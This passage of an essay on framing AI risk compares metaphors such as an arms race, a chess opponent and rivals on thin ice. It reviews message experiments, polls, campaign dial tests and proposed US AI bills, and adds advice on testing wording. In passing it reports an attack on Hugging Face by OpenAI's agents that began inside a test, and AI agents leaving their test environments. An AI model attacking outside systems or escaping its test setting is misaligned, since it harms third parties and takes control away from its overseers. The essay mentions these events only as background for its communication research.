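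If metaphors behave the same way, an official who says "race" and an opponent who says "slope" will each have much less influence in a debate than they would alone. People who hear both metaphors may also think about why the two conflict, which they would have no reason to do if they heard only one.

In a second set of experiments, published in 2010, Chong and Druckman gave people opposing messages weeks apart. The effect of the earlier message usually faded, so the later one had more influence. The exceptions were people who formed a firm opinion as they read the first message and kept it. The last metaphor heard before a decision may therefore have the most influence on most audiences, though people who take an early interest may be influenced most by the first one they hear.

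Suppose reading a metaphor once shifts opinion by 8 points, and half of any shift disappears each week. After three weeks, only 1 point remains. If people read the metaphor every week and each reading adds another 8 points, the shift builds up to 16 points just after each reading and falls to 8 just before the next. If they also read an equally strong opposing metaphor just as often, the two roughly cancel out. An experiment that measures opinion only once, right after one reading, would find a shift of 8 points in all three cases.

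An experiment based on a single reading can overstate a metaphor's influence, partly because participants are paid to read and are questioned afterwards, so they read more attentively than people who glance at a headline. But an experiment can understate the influence of a metaphor that is already widespread. If most participants have heard for years that AI is a race, one more mention will hardly change their views, and the group that reads a text without the metaphor will have the race in mind too. The two groups will give similar answers even if the metaphor has shaped the opinions of both.

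Experiments also start with a fixed set of choices. Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave everyone the same list of policies, but in politics somebody has to write the list. If officials who think of AI as a race never draft a proposal to slow down, the public will not get to vote on it, even if the word "race" has little effect on voters. Schön's argument about slums concerned this kind of influence, which an experiment that takes a few minutes can't measure. Case histories are better suited to finding it.

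## What experiments and polls show about AI messages

Researchers have tested many messages about AI on the public, but they have rarely compared two metaphors for the same facts. Most experiments compare different arguments, topics or speakers. Someone choosing between "race" and "slope" can still learn from these experiments by checking what differed between the messages in each one.

### The arms race experiment of 2018

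Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. A control group of 510 read nothing else, and the others each read one of three short articles.

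In the nationalist article, military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more to stay ahead, and an official compared China's program to the Manhattan Project. The article on war risks warned that both countries might rush to deploy military AI they couldn't control. It ended with Elon Musk calling competition over AI the most likely cause of a third world war. The "common humanity" article repeated the warning about deployment word for word but quoted Stephen Hawking instead of Musk. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world if people managed it properly.

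Participants then rated two statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even at the expense of some American advantages. The table shows the answers on investment, with average scores calculated from the published percentages.

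| Article | Agreed with investing more | Disagreed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 49% | 14% | 0.61 |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 0.54 |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 0.45 |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war risks article reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 percent, and that the articles otherwise did little to change people's preferences. The share of people who agreed fell by only 3 points. The 27 percent appears to be the fall in the average score, from 0.61 to 0.45, as a percentage of 0.61. That percentage depends on where zero falls on the scale. If the answers had been scored from 1 to 5, the same answers would have produced a fall from 3.61 to 3.45, which is less than 5 percent. Expressed as a correlation, the effect is about 0.08, close to the small average advantage of metaphorical over literal messages.

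The effect may also be partly luck. Each of the three articles was compared with the control group on two statements, which gives six comparisons. If no article had an effect, at least one of six independent comparisons would pass the usual statistical test about a quarter of the time.

The common humanity article gives another reason for doubt. It contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons, yet its readers answered almost exactly as the control group did. Perhaps Musk's prediction of a world war, rather than the warning, changed people's minds, or perhaps Hawking's hopeful ending offset the warning. The experiment can't settle this, because the speaker changed along with the message.

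The main limitation for anyone choosing a metaphor is that all four groups, including the control group, read about an arms race, and both policy statements mentioned it again. Zhang and Dafoe compared arguments about an arms race, so their results don't show how people would have answered after reading about a "competition" or a shared danger. Any effect of the phrase "arms race" itself would have been present in all four groups.

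The nationalist article came closest to adding a metaphor, since it referred to the Manhattan Project and the nuclear competition, but it didn't raise support for military investment. However, with about 500 people in each group, the experiment had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points in agreement, so it could easily have missed an effect of the size metaphors usually have.

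No later experiment appears to have varied the phrase while keeping the facts the same. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* describes a related randomized experiment that reminded Chinese internet users of their country's technological conflict with the US, including competition in AI. According to the title, this made people more willing to share their data. If so, thinking about the rivalry can lead people to give up a protection, as opponents of AI safety rules would like Americans to do. But a reminder in plain words, without the race metaphor, might have the same effect.

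### Longer articles about benefits and dangers

The articles in the 2018 experiment were only a paragraph or two long. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, the chapter that describes the experiment, Zhang and Dafoe suggest testing opinion pieces and videos, which might persuade more people.

Longer articles about AI in general have since had larger effects. In May 2024, about 1,700 Americans read a roughly 400-word mock news article on either the benefits or the dangers of AI, while 1,330 others read only a short definition. Both articles covered the same subjects, including jobs, health care and education. On a seven-point scale, the dangers article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67, and the benefits article raised it by 0.24. The dangers article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, but the benefits article didn't reduce it.

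These figures may be slightly too high. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but could not screen the control group this way because it had no article to read. The remaining readers may have been more attentive than the control group.

In 2021 Bingaman and colleagues tested one-sentence messages paired with pictures. Of the people warned that AI "could spell the end of humanity", 55 percent supported developing it, compared with 58 percent of those who saw no message. The researchers called this warning the "Pandora's Box" frame, but the sentence didn't mention a box, so participants never read that metaphor.

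The two experiments used different questions, but the longer articles seem to have had the larger effect, probably because they gave people more reasons to change their minds. A metaphor in a headline is closer in length to the single sentence than to the articles. A writer with 400 words can explain the metaphor and add evidence, but an experiment on the whole article won't show how much of the effect came from the metaphor.

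### Describing AI as if it were a person

People often describe AI with words for human activities, such as "thinks" or "decides". These words are small metaphors. They suggest that AI is a player with aims of its own, as comparisons with a chess opponent or an owl do more openly. Critics worry that such language misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes people's opinions.

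Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 participants in the United States through an online platform and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. In the main part of the experiment, 718 people read seven or eight pages explaining either large language models or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half the packets described the systems in human-like terms. For example, readers of one packet read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while readers of the plainer version read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

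Hou and colleagues measured 13 opinions, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favor of an effect means the data are 10 times as probable with the effect as without it. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can also provide evidence that there is no effect.

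For the two technologies together, the evidence favored no difference between human-like and plain language on 12 of the 13 opinions and was inconclusive on whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favored no difference on only seven opinions. It was inconclusive on whether people could lose control of AI, the opinion that matters most for messages about extreme risk.

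Another 97 people read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks. One passage compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much more negative (Bayes factor about 147,000). They also became less confident that testing could make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). This second result is less secure because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading, and the later questions may themselves have prompted more doubt.

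The evidence was inconclusive on whether the same packet made people more afraid of losing control of AI. People who read several pages about catastrophe became gloomier about AI, but not clearly more convinced of the danger that a chess or owl metaphor describes. A speaker trying to explain loss of control may therefore frighten an audience without getting the idea across.

The Doomsday readers also used more human-like language when they described a conversation with a chatbot in their own words. Hou and colleagues call this evidence strong, but their Bayes factor is only 2.7, lower than one they call weak elsewhere. If the effect is real, people may pick up human-like metaphors from stories about what AI could do, even when nobody chose those metaphors deliberately.

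These results make it more likely that the metaphors in the survey by Cheng and colleagues partly reflected the trust people already had in AI. But Hou and colleagues didn't measure trust in the same way, and they point out that years of exposure to human-like language might have a larger effect than a single reading.

Their experiment is weaker evidence about whether to use a race or a slope as the metaphor, because they tried to change only the style and keep the content the same, while a race and a slope imply different things. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. If they are right, a metaphor will have more effect when it changes what people believe about the situation.

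### Message tests by campaigners

Groups that want stronger AI rules have run their own tests. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would lead people to sign petitions or contact their representatives. The team came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and its stated aim was to build public demand for policies that reduce AI risks.

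In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages they might otherwise have rated equally highly.

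Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method measures only how the messages compare with one another. If none of the 18 had changed people's willingness to act, one would still have come first and another last. Trippenbach and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition. Their test supports leading with jobs or children when a campaign has room for one topic, but it doesn't show that messages about extinction have no effect. The Doomsday packet lowered people's opinion of AI considerably, and a message can do that and still rank below one about jobs.

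With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can also make a topic look weak. One of the mental health messages, which described AI as a good therapist that made its user doubt what was real, scored low enough to pull down the whole theme. Without it, the theme's average would have been zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why existential risk fails to move people. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test couldn't separate these explanations, but fear of thinking about death seems unlikely to be the main reason. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, and messages about them scored higher. In focus groups about children, participants kept returning to young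 people who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. The difficulty of imagining the danger is a better explanation, and a good metaphor could help with it. The test didn't compare a metaphor with a plain statement of the same risk.

### When a real incident replaces a warning

By the following summer, campaigners had a real incident to describe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women held in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. The document doesn't give the number of participants. It doesn't name a client either, but it calls one script "pro-safety" and describes the opposing script as full of weak arguments, so it is best read as advice to one side.

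The first-round script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a sizable persuasive effect and that future dangers no longer seemed implausible.

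The new script also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The firm gives no scores for either round, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the incident. Still, an event would plausibly persuade people who distrust technology executives. They have to decide whether to believe Amodei's warning, whereas OpenAI has confirmed that the attack took place.

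After hearing about Hugging Face, participants brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films. The script's mention of Hollywood probably encouraged them. These films are mostly about machines that turn on people and have little to do with companies that keep going because they fear each other. A speaker who uses the incident to explain why developers don't slow down will also have to describe the rivalry between them.

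Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face attack, and finally discussing catastrophe and the rules that might prevent it. This is compatible with the results of Trippenbach and colleagues, who found catastrophe weakest when it competed with other topics for attention. But they ran their survey nine months before the attack, and existential risk might do better now that people can connect it with a real event.

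Both groups compared topics and arguments, and a winning topic doesn't make the metaphor in the same message a good one. Suppose a campaign tries a race and a slope on two topics, and these are the shares of people who support a safety rule afterwards (the numbers are invented):

| | Message about jobs | Message about extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 40% | 30% |
| Slope | 44% | 34% |

The slope metaphor scores 4 points higher than the race on either topic, and messages about jobs score 10 points higher than messages about extinction with either metaphor. A campaign that tested only the race message about jobs and the slope message about extinction would get 40 and 34 percent, and might conclude that the race was the better metaphor. It would need to test all four combinations to find out that the race message scored higher because of its topic.

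Engagious also reports that conservatives were more receptive to specific measures, such as a "kill switch" or compulsory incident reports, than to the idea of "more regulation". This may help someone writing the end of a speech, where a clear request can follow any metaphor. Engagious reports no comparison between "kill switch" and a plainer name for the same measure, so the finding doesn't show that "kill switch" works better.

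### Wanting to lead and wanting safety

Polls can make the same public look eager to win a race or eager for restraint, depending on the question. The answers below come from the control group in the 2018 experiment, except those on careful management, which come from the whole survey.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The US should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this makes the arms race worse | 49% | 14% |
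| The US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this means giving up some advantages | 48% | 16% |
| AI and/or robots require careful management | 82% | 6% |

A newspaper could accurately report from the top row that Americans want to beat China, or from the next that they want to work with China, but either report would be incomplete. People's answers to the two statements were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.06 in the control group and only −0.12 even among those who had just read about the risk of war. If the answers were entirely unrelated, about a quarter of people would have agreed with both statements.

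This limits what a campaigner can conclude from a poll that asks only about leadership. Someone who wants the United States to stay ahead may also support an agreement with China, and a metaphor that presents the two as opposites may create a conflict that many people don't feel. But governments sometimes have to choose, and a poll that lets people agree with everything doesn't show what they would give up.

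How well a message about a race works also depends on who people think is winning. In the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half the participants to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese AI research. For the United States, 46 percent answered "above average" or "best in the world", compared with 53 percent for China. Around a quarter of each group didn't know. "We must catch up" would have matched what many participants believed better than "we mustn't lose our lead". Opinions may have changed, so anyone using the race metaphor today should find out who their audience thinks is ahead.

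*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers combined the features at random so they could measure how much each one affected a proposal's chance of being chosen.

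Safety made the largest difference to which proposals people chose. They picked proposals aimed at safety roughly 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation 44 percent. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. They favored safety whether the proposals were about AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. Safety was more popular than innovation in every country, though in China the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

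This is better evidence than an agree-or-disagree question would give that people will put safety ahead of innovation. Participants had read a balanced account of risks and benefits, so the result also counts against the assumption that people accept safety rules only after a speaker frightens them. But innovation isn't the same as a lead over a rival, and no proposal came with the warning that China might ignore the rules and get ahead, the objection that race language makes prominent. If the researchers had added a fourth feature, whether rival countries would follow the same rules, they could have measured how much that objection matters.

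People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, but Chinese participants preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that the leading countries will slow down together. Lundgren and Tallberg think the Chinese and American results reflect the two countries' position as the main AI powers, which is plausible, although their survey didn't test the reason. A lack of preference isn't opposition, and participants rated even the less popular options above the midpoint of the scale.

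The Engagious focus groups suggest how Americans might respond to a message that does mention the rival. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. They accepted that there was a race and concluded that both countries needed the same rules. Neither Engagious nor Lundgren and Tallberg tested whether calling it a race made people more or less likely to reach that conclusion.

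The public may also be the wrong group to test if a speech is meant for officials and executives. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a university education and managerial or professional jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. This group was more likely than others to want governments in charge instead of technology companies. A speaker addressing them may have to make a stronger case for putting safety first, but can assume more support for public authority.

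## Choosing, wording and testing a metaphor

Suppose an adviser has ten minutes to brief legislators on a proposed rule. Every leading AI developer would have to pause a large training run at a set point until the model passed safety tests. The adviser could compare the situation to an arms race, a chess game against a stronger player, or a group of rivals on thin ice, the image Katja Grace used in Time. She can choose among them in seven steps.

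1. State the claim literally.
2. Answer the six questions about the situation.
3. List candidate metaphors, including the option of using none.
4. Mark what each one gets right, gets wrong and leaves out.
5. Reject any metaphor whose main entailment contradicts the claim.
6. Add a sentence saying where the comparison fails, or pair it with a second metaphor.
7. Test the wording.

The rule is invented, but Congress had several similar bills by December 2026. The closest is H.R. 10538. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would stop developers from training the most powerful systems until a new government department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The SAFE AI Act, a draft, would let a federal testing body limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026)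 calls it the strongest of three serious bills.

### The claim and the situation

Without a metaphor, the adviser's claim is that a serious failure at one leading developer could harm everyone, and that each developer would lose business if it were the only one to wait for safety tests, so the law should make all of them wait.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, shows why it helps to write this down first. People think of a kill switch as a button that stops a machine at once. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have to be able to shut down their systems, but would have 15 days to report an incident, after which the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face. But that attack began inside a test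 of an unreleased model, and the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured tests and involve systems companies offer to others. A legislator who knew only the bill's name would probably assume it covered the attack.

The six questions show what the metaphor has to convey. This briefing can describe AI as a hazard, because the case for testing doesn't depend on whether AI has aims of its own. It also doesn't need to specify which game the developers are in, since the rule would help in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. But legislators need to understand that there are several developers, that one failure could harm them all, and that a law could make them all wait. They should also know that the law wouldn't bind developers in China.

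The adviser can use the metaphor to explain to legislators why the developers don't wait voluntarily. It doesn't have to persuade legislators that AI matters, because most people in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 elections said that AI and data centers were an important factor in their vote (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Marking the candidates

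| | What the briefing needs | Arms race | Chess against a stronger player | Rivals on thin ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Several developers, and lawmakers who can bind them | Partly right: rivals, but hostile states | Wrong: humanity against an AI | Right about the rivals, leaves out lawmakers |
| Options | Continue or wait | Right: build or stop | Wrong: every turn requires a move | Right: run, walk or wait |
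| Payoffs | A lead is worth something, and one failure can harm everyone | Partly right: both sides pay, but one can win | Wrong: the AI gains what people lose | Right about the rivals, leaves out the public |
| Information | Nobody knows how close a failure is or what rivals will do | Right about intentions, leaves out accidents | Wrong: everything is on the board | Right about the danger, but everyone can see who is running |
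| Timing | The question returns with every large training run | Right: no finish | Wrong: one game with a clear end | Partly right: one crossing, with a far shore |
| Agreements | A law can make every developer wait | Right: treaties | Wrong: a certain winner needs no agreement | Leaves out anyone who could enforce a halt |
| Main entailment | Everyone should wait for the tests | We must not be the first to stop | We will lose if we play | Everyone should slow down |

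The arms race gets a lot right, but the last row is the reason not to choose it here. Many American legislators will assume that the other side is China, which the rule can't stop, so "we must not be the first to stop" becomes a reason to vote against the rule. The same metaphor might be a good choice in a briefing on a treaty that bound both countries.

The chess metaphor conflicts with a different part of the claim. The rule lets a developer continue once its model passes the tests, but the metaphor implies that a player who is certain to lose shouldn't start the game. It better supports a ban on superintelligence, which H.R. 10538 would also impose.

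The main entailments in the table are guesses, but the adviser can easily check them, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky did with a real virus and a real beast. She could ask two dozen people what rivals on a real frozen lake should do if the ice looks thin, without mentioning AI. If most say "wait until someone checks it", the image supports the rule. If most say "go back to shore", it supports a ban, and the adviser will have to reword the metaphor.

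### The final wording

The ice metaphor still lacks a safety test and someone who can make everyone stop. The first is easy to add, because people who fish on frozen lakes drill holes to measure the ice before they walk out. The rule itself supplies the second. The briefing could then say:

> The leading AI developers are like rivals crossing a frozen lake. Each is afraid to stop while the others keep going, and if one of them breaks the ice, they all fall in. This rule would make all of them wait until someone has measured the ice ahead. But an AI failure could also hurt people who had no part in developing it, and nobody can measure the danger of an AI model as reliably as the thickness of ice. The rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so we would still need an agreement with China.

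A literal sentence about who could get hurt is quicker than putting the public on the lake too, riding on sleds behind the rivals, because the adviser would then have to explain the sleds. She also needs the sentence about measurement, because without it the image could suggest that a model that passes the tests is certainly safe.

Some legislators will reply that AI is a race whatever the adviser calls it. Grace has found this hard to answer, because people can see the companies racing. She compares denying that AI is a race to pointing at chess champions in the middle of fierce games and saying that this isn't a chess tournament. The denial could be true if all the prizes were for checkers, but it would need explaining. She thinks the difference between what people are doing and what would benefit them is too subtle for people to keep track of in most conversations.

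With these legislators, the adviser could use a second metaphor that accepts the race, such as the safety car in Formula One. When the track is dangerous, all the drivers slow down behind the safety car and nobody may overtake. The comparison shows that a rule can slow every competitor without changing their order. However, the leading developer will notice that the cars behind catch up, so the leader loses most of its advantage. The adviser would do best to save the safety car for answering questions, because using it in the opening would bring back the image of a finish line that the adviser has just avoided.

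### Using no metaphor

The same briefing is shorter without the lake:

> A serious failure at one leading AI developer could harm everyone. Each developer is afraid to stop for safety tests while the others keep going. This rule would make all of them wait until their models pass. The tests are imperfect. The rule also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so we would still need an agreement with China.

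This version should be the default if every metaphor fails the fifth step or the audience already understands the situation. The metaphor's benefit has to justify about 40 extra words, and in earlier experiments metaphors had only a small average advantage over literal wording.

Legislators also respond to plain information. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, engagement was 34 percent higher for stories and 28 percent higher for expert information. They treat the two approaches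 as equally effective.

These are relative increases, so if 3 in 100 control offices had responded, a 34 percent increase would mean 4 in 100. Clicking a link also doesn't show that a legislator understood or agreed with anything.

The emails also varied in subject. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). In both parties, emails about ethics got as much engagement as those about competition. At least in late 2021, an adviser didn't need to mention a race with China to get a legislator's attention.

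### How FrameWorks tested its metaphors

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026), a guide for advocates, recommends two metaphors, that AI *echoes* society's biases and that it *amplifies* them. The FrameWorks Institute is an American nonprofit that studies how people talk about social issues. A methods supplement with the same title describes how the institute tested the metaphors.

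In December 2022, FrameWorks interviewed 50 people individually and showed them candidate metaphors for biased AI: an amplifier, steroids, a telescope, the plot of a film, a credit score, a rigged game, and a saw cutting a groove. Participants understood that an amplifier boosts whatever passes through it, and could apply this to bias in data. They also suggested solutions, including regulation and better training for programmers. Interviews are useful mainly because they show what people infer from a metaphor before anyone gives them a list of answers.

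FrameWorks also held six group sessions, with six people each, to see how well its frames worked when people discussed them. These sessions tested values and examples from areas such as policing, but not the metaphors. FrameWorks says it used the sessions to refine what went into the surveys, but by its own dates the last survey ended in March 2023 and the sessions took place that August. A communicator copying the method should hold the sessions first, since problems are easier to fix before a survey than after one.

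The three survey waves ran between July 2022 and March 2023 and had 7,867 American participants in total (1,557, 2,931 and 3,379). In each wave, a control group read no message and everyone else read a short one before answering questions. The first wave tested the amplifier metaphor and a "shred" metaphor, in which AI tears data into strips and tapes them back together. The third tested the echo, amplifier and data mining metaphors, along with messages about a "rigged" system.

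FrameWorks kept the echo and amplifier metaphors and dropped the others, whose scores it did not publish. The table shows the percentage change in agreement for each of the two it kept, compared with the control group.

| Message | Statement | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% (not significant) |
| Echo, plus a claim that powerful people control AI | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
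| Amplifier | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |
| Amplifier | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% (marginal) |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with results from other studies, because FrameWorks doesn't report how widely the answers varied. If the control group had averaged 60 on the 100-point scale, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 20, a rise of 6.5 percent would be about 4 points, or 0.2 standard deviations.

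It's also hard to know how much the metaphors contributed, because the control group read nothing, while the echo group read a definition of AI, an account of the people who build it, and a statement that society is biased, besides the metaphor itself. The echo metaphor had little effect until FrameWorks added the claim about power, which is literal and might have worked just as well alone. A plain explanation that AI is only as good as its data raised agreement with one statement about harm by 7.24 percent, more than either metaphor did.

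FrameWorks could have compared its two metaphors directly, because its third wave included an echo message and an amplifier message that were nearly identical except for the metaphor. But the published results compare each only with the control group. With 14 messages and five outcomes each, the third wave would have 70 comparisons, and three or four could be expected to pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance.

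The project's subject was bias, so its results don't show how to explain a catastrophe. FrameWorks counts it as a success that its definitions of AI calmed people who feared AI might take over, but an adviser explaining why a failure could harm everyone might find that result unwelcome. In the first wave, participants rated their support for halting AI development at existing companies until an independent ethical assessment was complete. That proposal is quite close to the adviser's rule, but FrameWorks published no result for it, or for whether either metaphor increased support for any policy.

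The toolkit that followed, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), tells advocates not to describe AI as if it had intentions or agency, which rules out comparing it to a chess opponent. This advice suits messages about bias, where the harm comes from human choices about data and use. Following it would be a mistake in a message about AI agents that leave their test environments, because a reader who thinks of AI only as a process for finding patterns will have trouble understanding how the agents got out. The ice metaphor is compatible with the toolkit because the developers are the only ones in it who make decisions.

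### What to ask, and how many people to ask

The adviser's own test should compare the ice wording with the plain wording, since both give the same facts. Adding a race version would show whether the choice of metaphor matters, and a group that reads nothing would show whether any briefing has an effect.

The test should include questions about what people inferred from the metaphor as well as whether they support the rule, because they can support it for reasons the adviser doesn't intend. Someone who wants American companies to pause while the army builds its own AI might also support it.

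| What to measure | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Who is involved in this situation? (in the reader's own words) | People describe two hostile countries |
| Joint loss | If one company's AI fails badly, what happens to its competitors? | "They benefit" |
| Agreements | Could the companies all agree to wait? What would make them keep to it? | "Nothing would" |
| Policy | Do you support this rule? (described in the same words to everyone) | Support rises only for a total ban, or for going faster |
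| Trust | Was this message accurate and fair? | Trust falls among people who doubt that AI is dangerous |

People should answer the question about players before they see the other questions, which would suggest answers to it. The adviser should also choose one main comparison in advance. Otherwise she can look through all the answers afterwards and report whichever comparison favors her metaphor.

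The number of people needed depends on the smallest effect the adviser wants to detect. Researchers often aim for 80 percent power, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect of that size. With two equal groups and the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, the number needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations.

| Effect in standard deviations | Equivalent gap on a yes-or-no question when opinion is evenly split | People per group |
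|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 points | about 63 |
| 0.2 | 10 points | about 390 |
| 0.14 | 7 points | about 800 |
| 0.1 | 5 points | about 1,570 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In earlier experiments, metaphors outperformed literal language by about 0.14 standard deviations on average, so 800 people per group is a sensible target for comparing the ice metaphor with the plain version. If FrameWorks divided its third wave equally, each group had about 225 people, giving the test a 56 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and an 18 percent chance of detecting one of 0.1. FrameWorks may therefore have dropped some metaphors that worked as well as those it kept.

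Stricter standards require more people. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues wanted a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), and they used a stricter significance threshold because they were comparing three messages. They needed about 818 people per group instead of 390. Detecting a difference of 0.2 in a metaphor's effect between two parties of equal size takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2.

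There aren't enough legislators for a test this large. Two groups of 390 would take 780 people, and Congress has only 535 members. *How new issues become polarized* surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states. A test that split them in half could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, far larger than a metaphor is likely to have.

An adviser can instead test the wording on members of the public and interview a few former legislators or their staff to find out what they infer from it. If she has a large mailing list, she can send each office one of the two versions at random, as Schiff and Schiff did. She could also vary the briefings themselves. The political scientist Adam Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that he met about 75 members of a Southern state legislature to brief them on real bills, providing information at random to see whether it changed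 their positions. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills, which would be enough for each legislator to hear some with a metaphor and others without. Comparing each legislator's answers across briefings would take fewer people than comparing two separate groups.

### How a choice goes wrong

Some metaphors leave a role unnamed, and the audience decides who fills it. Stone suspected that war language without a named enemy leads people to think of a foreign one, and FrameWorks warns that people who hear that AI echoes bias may blame individual programmers instead of society. The lake metaphor leaves open who is running. In a test, answers to the open question about players would show whether this is a problem. The adviser's wording mentions China, so an answer that merely mentions it wouldn't be a bad sign, but she should worry if readers describe Chinese developers as attackers instead of as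 others who could fall through the ice. If they do, she should say who the rivals are and that all of them are at risk.

Two metaphors can also work against each other. Suppose a test of the rule gives these results (the numbers are invented):

| Wording | Support for the rule |
|---|---|
| Plain | 50% |
| Ice | 56% |
| Race | 44% |
| Ice and race together | 50% |

An adviser who tested only the combined version against the plain one would wrongly conclude that metaphors make no difference, because her two metaphors each moved people by 6 points but in opposite directions, so the effects cancelled out. FrameWorks recommends using the echo and amplifier metaphors together. They probably don't conflict, since both are about sound and both describe bias as spreading, but none of FrameWorks' survey messages combined them.

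An overstated metaphor can raise alarm while lowering trust. "One more step and we all drown" would be more vivid than the adviser's wording, but nobody knows that the next training run will be the one that fails. This version would score better on a test that measured only concern. To detect a loss of trust, the adviser should also ask participants whether the message was fair, then give them the strongest objection to the rule and ask again.

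Vaccine research suggests that audiences notice some exaggeration but not all of it. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 participants chose which of four messages they trusted most. Twenty-eight percent chose a message that reported benefits and harms openly, and 19 percent chose one that reported them in different ways to make the benefits look large and the harms small. But 29 percent chose a message that gave an impressive figure for the benefit and left out the harms. So the adviser can't treat readers' trust as evidence that her wording is fair, and has to check it against the six questions herself.

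An opponent may also use the same image. Ralph Waldo Emerson wrote that "in skating over thin ice our safety is in our speed", and a lobbyist could quote him to argue that stopping is the dangerous choice, or simply say that whoever reaches the far shore first gets the riches. To test for this, the adviser can show one group the ice message followed by the lobbyist's reply, and another group the plain message followed by an equally strong plain reply. If the first group ends up less supportive than the second, the image is helping the opposition. She might then use the plain message, or keep the image and prepare an answer, for example that Emerson's skaters are no safer when several of them speed over the same patch of ice.

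### Whether to persuade or only inform

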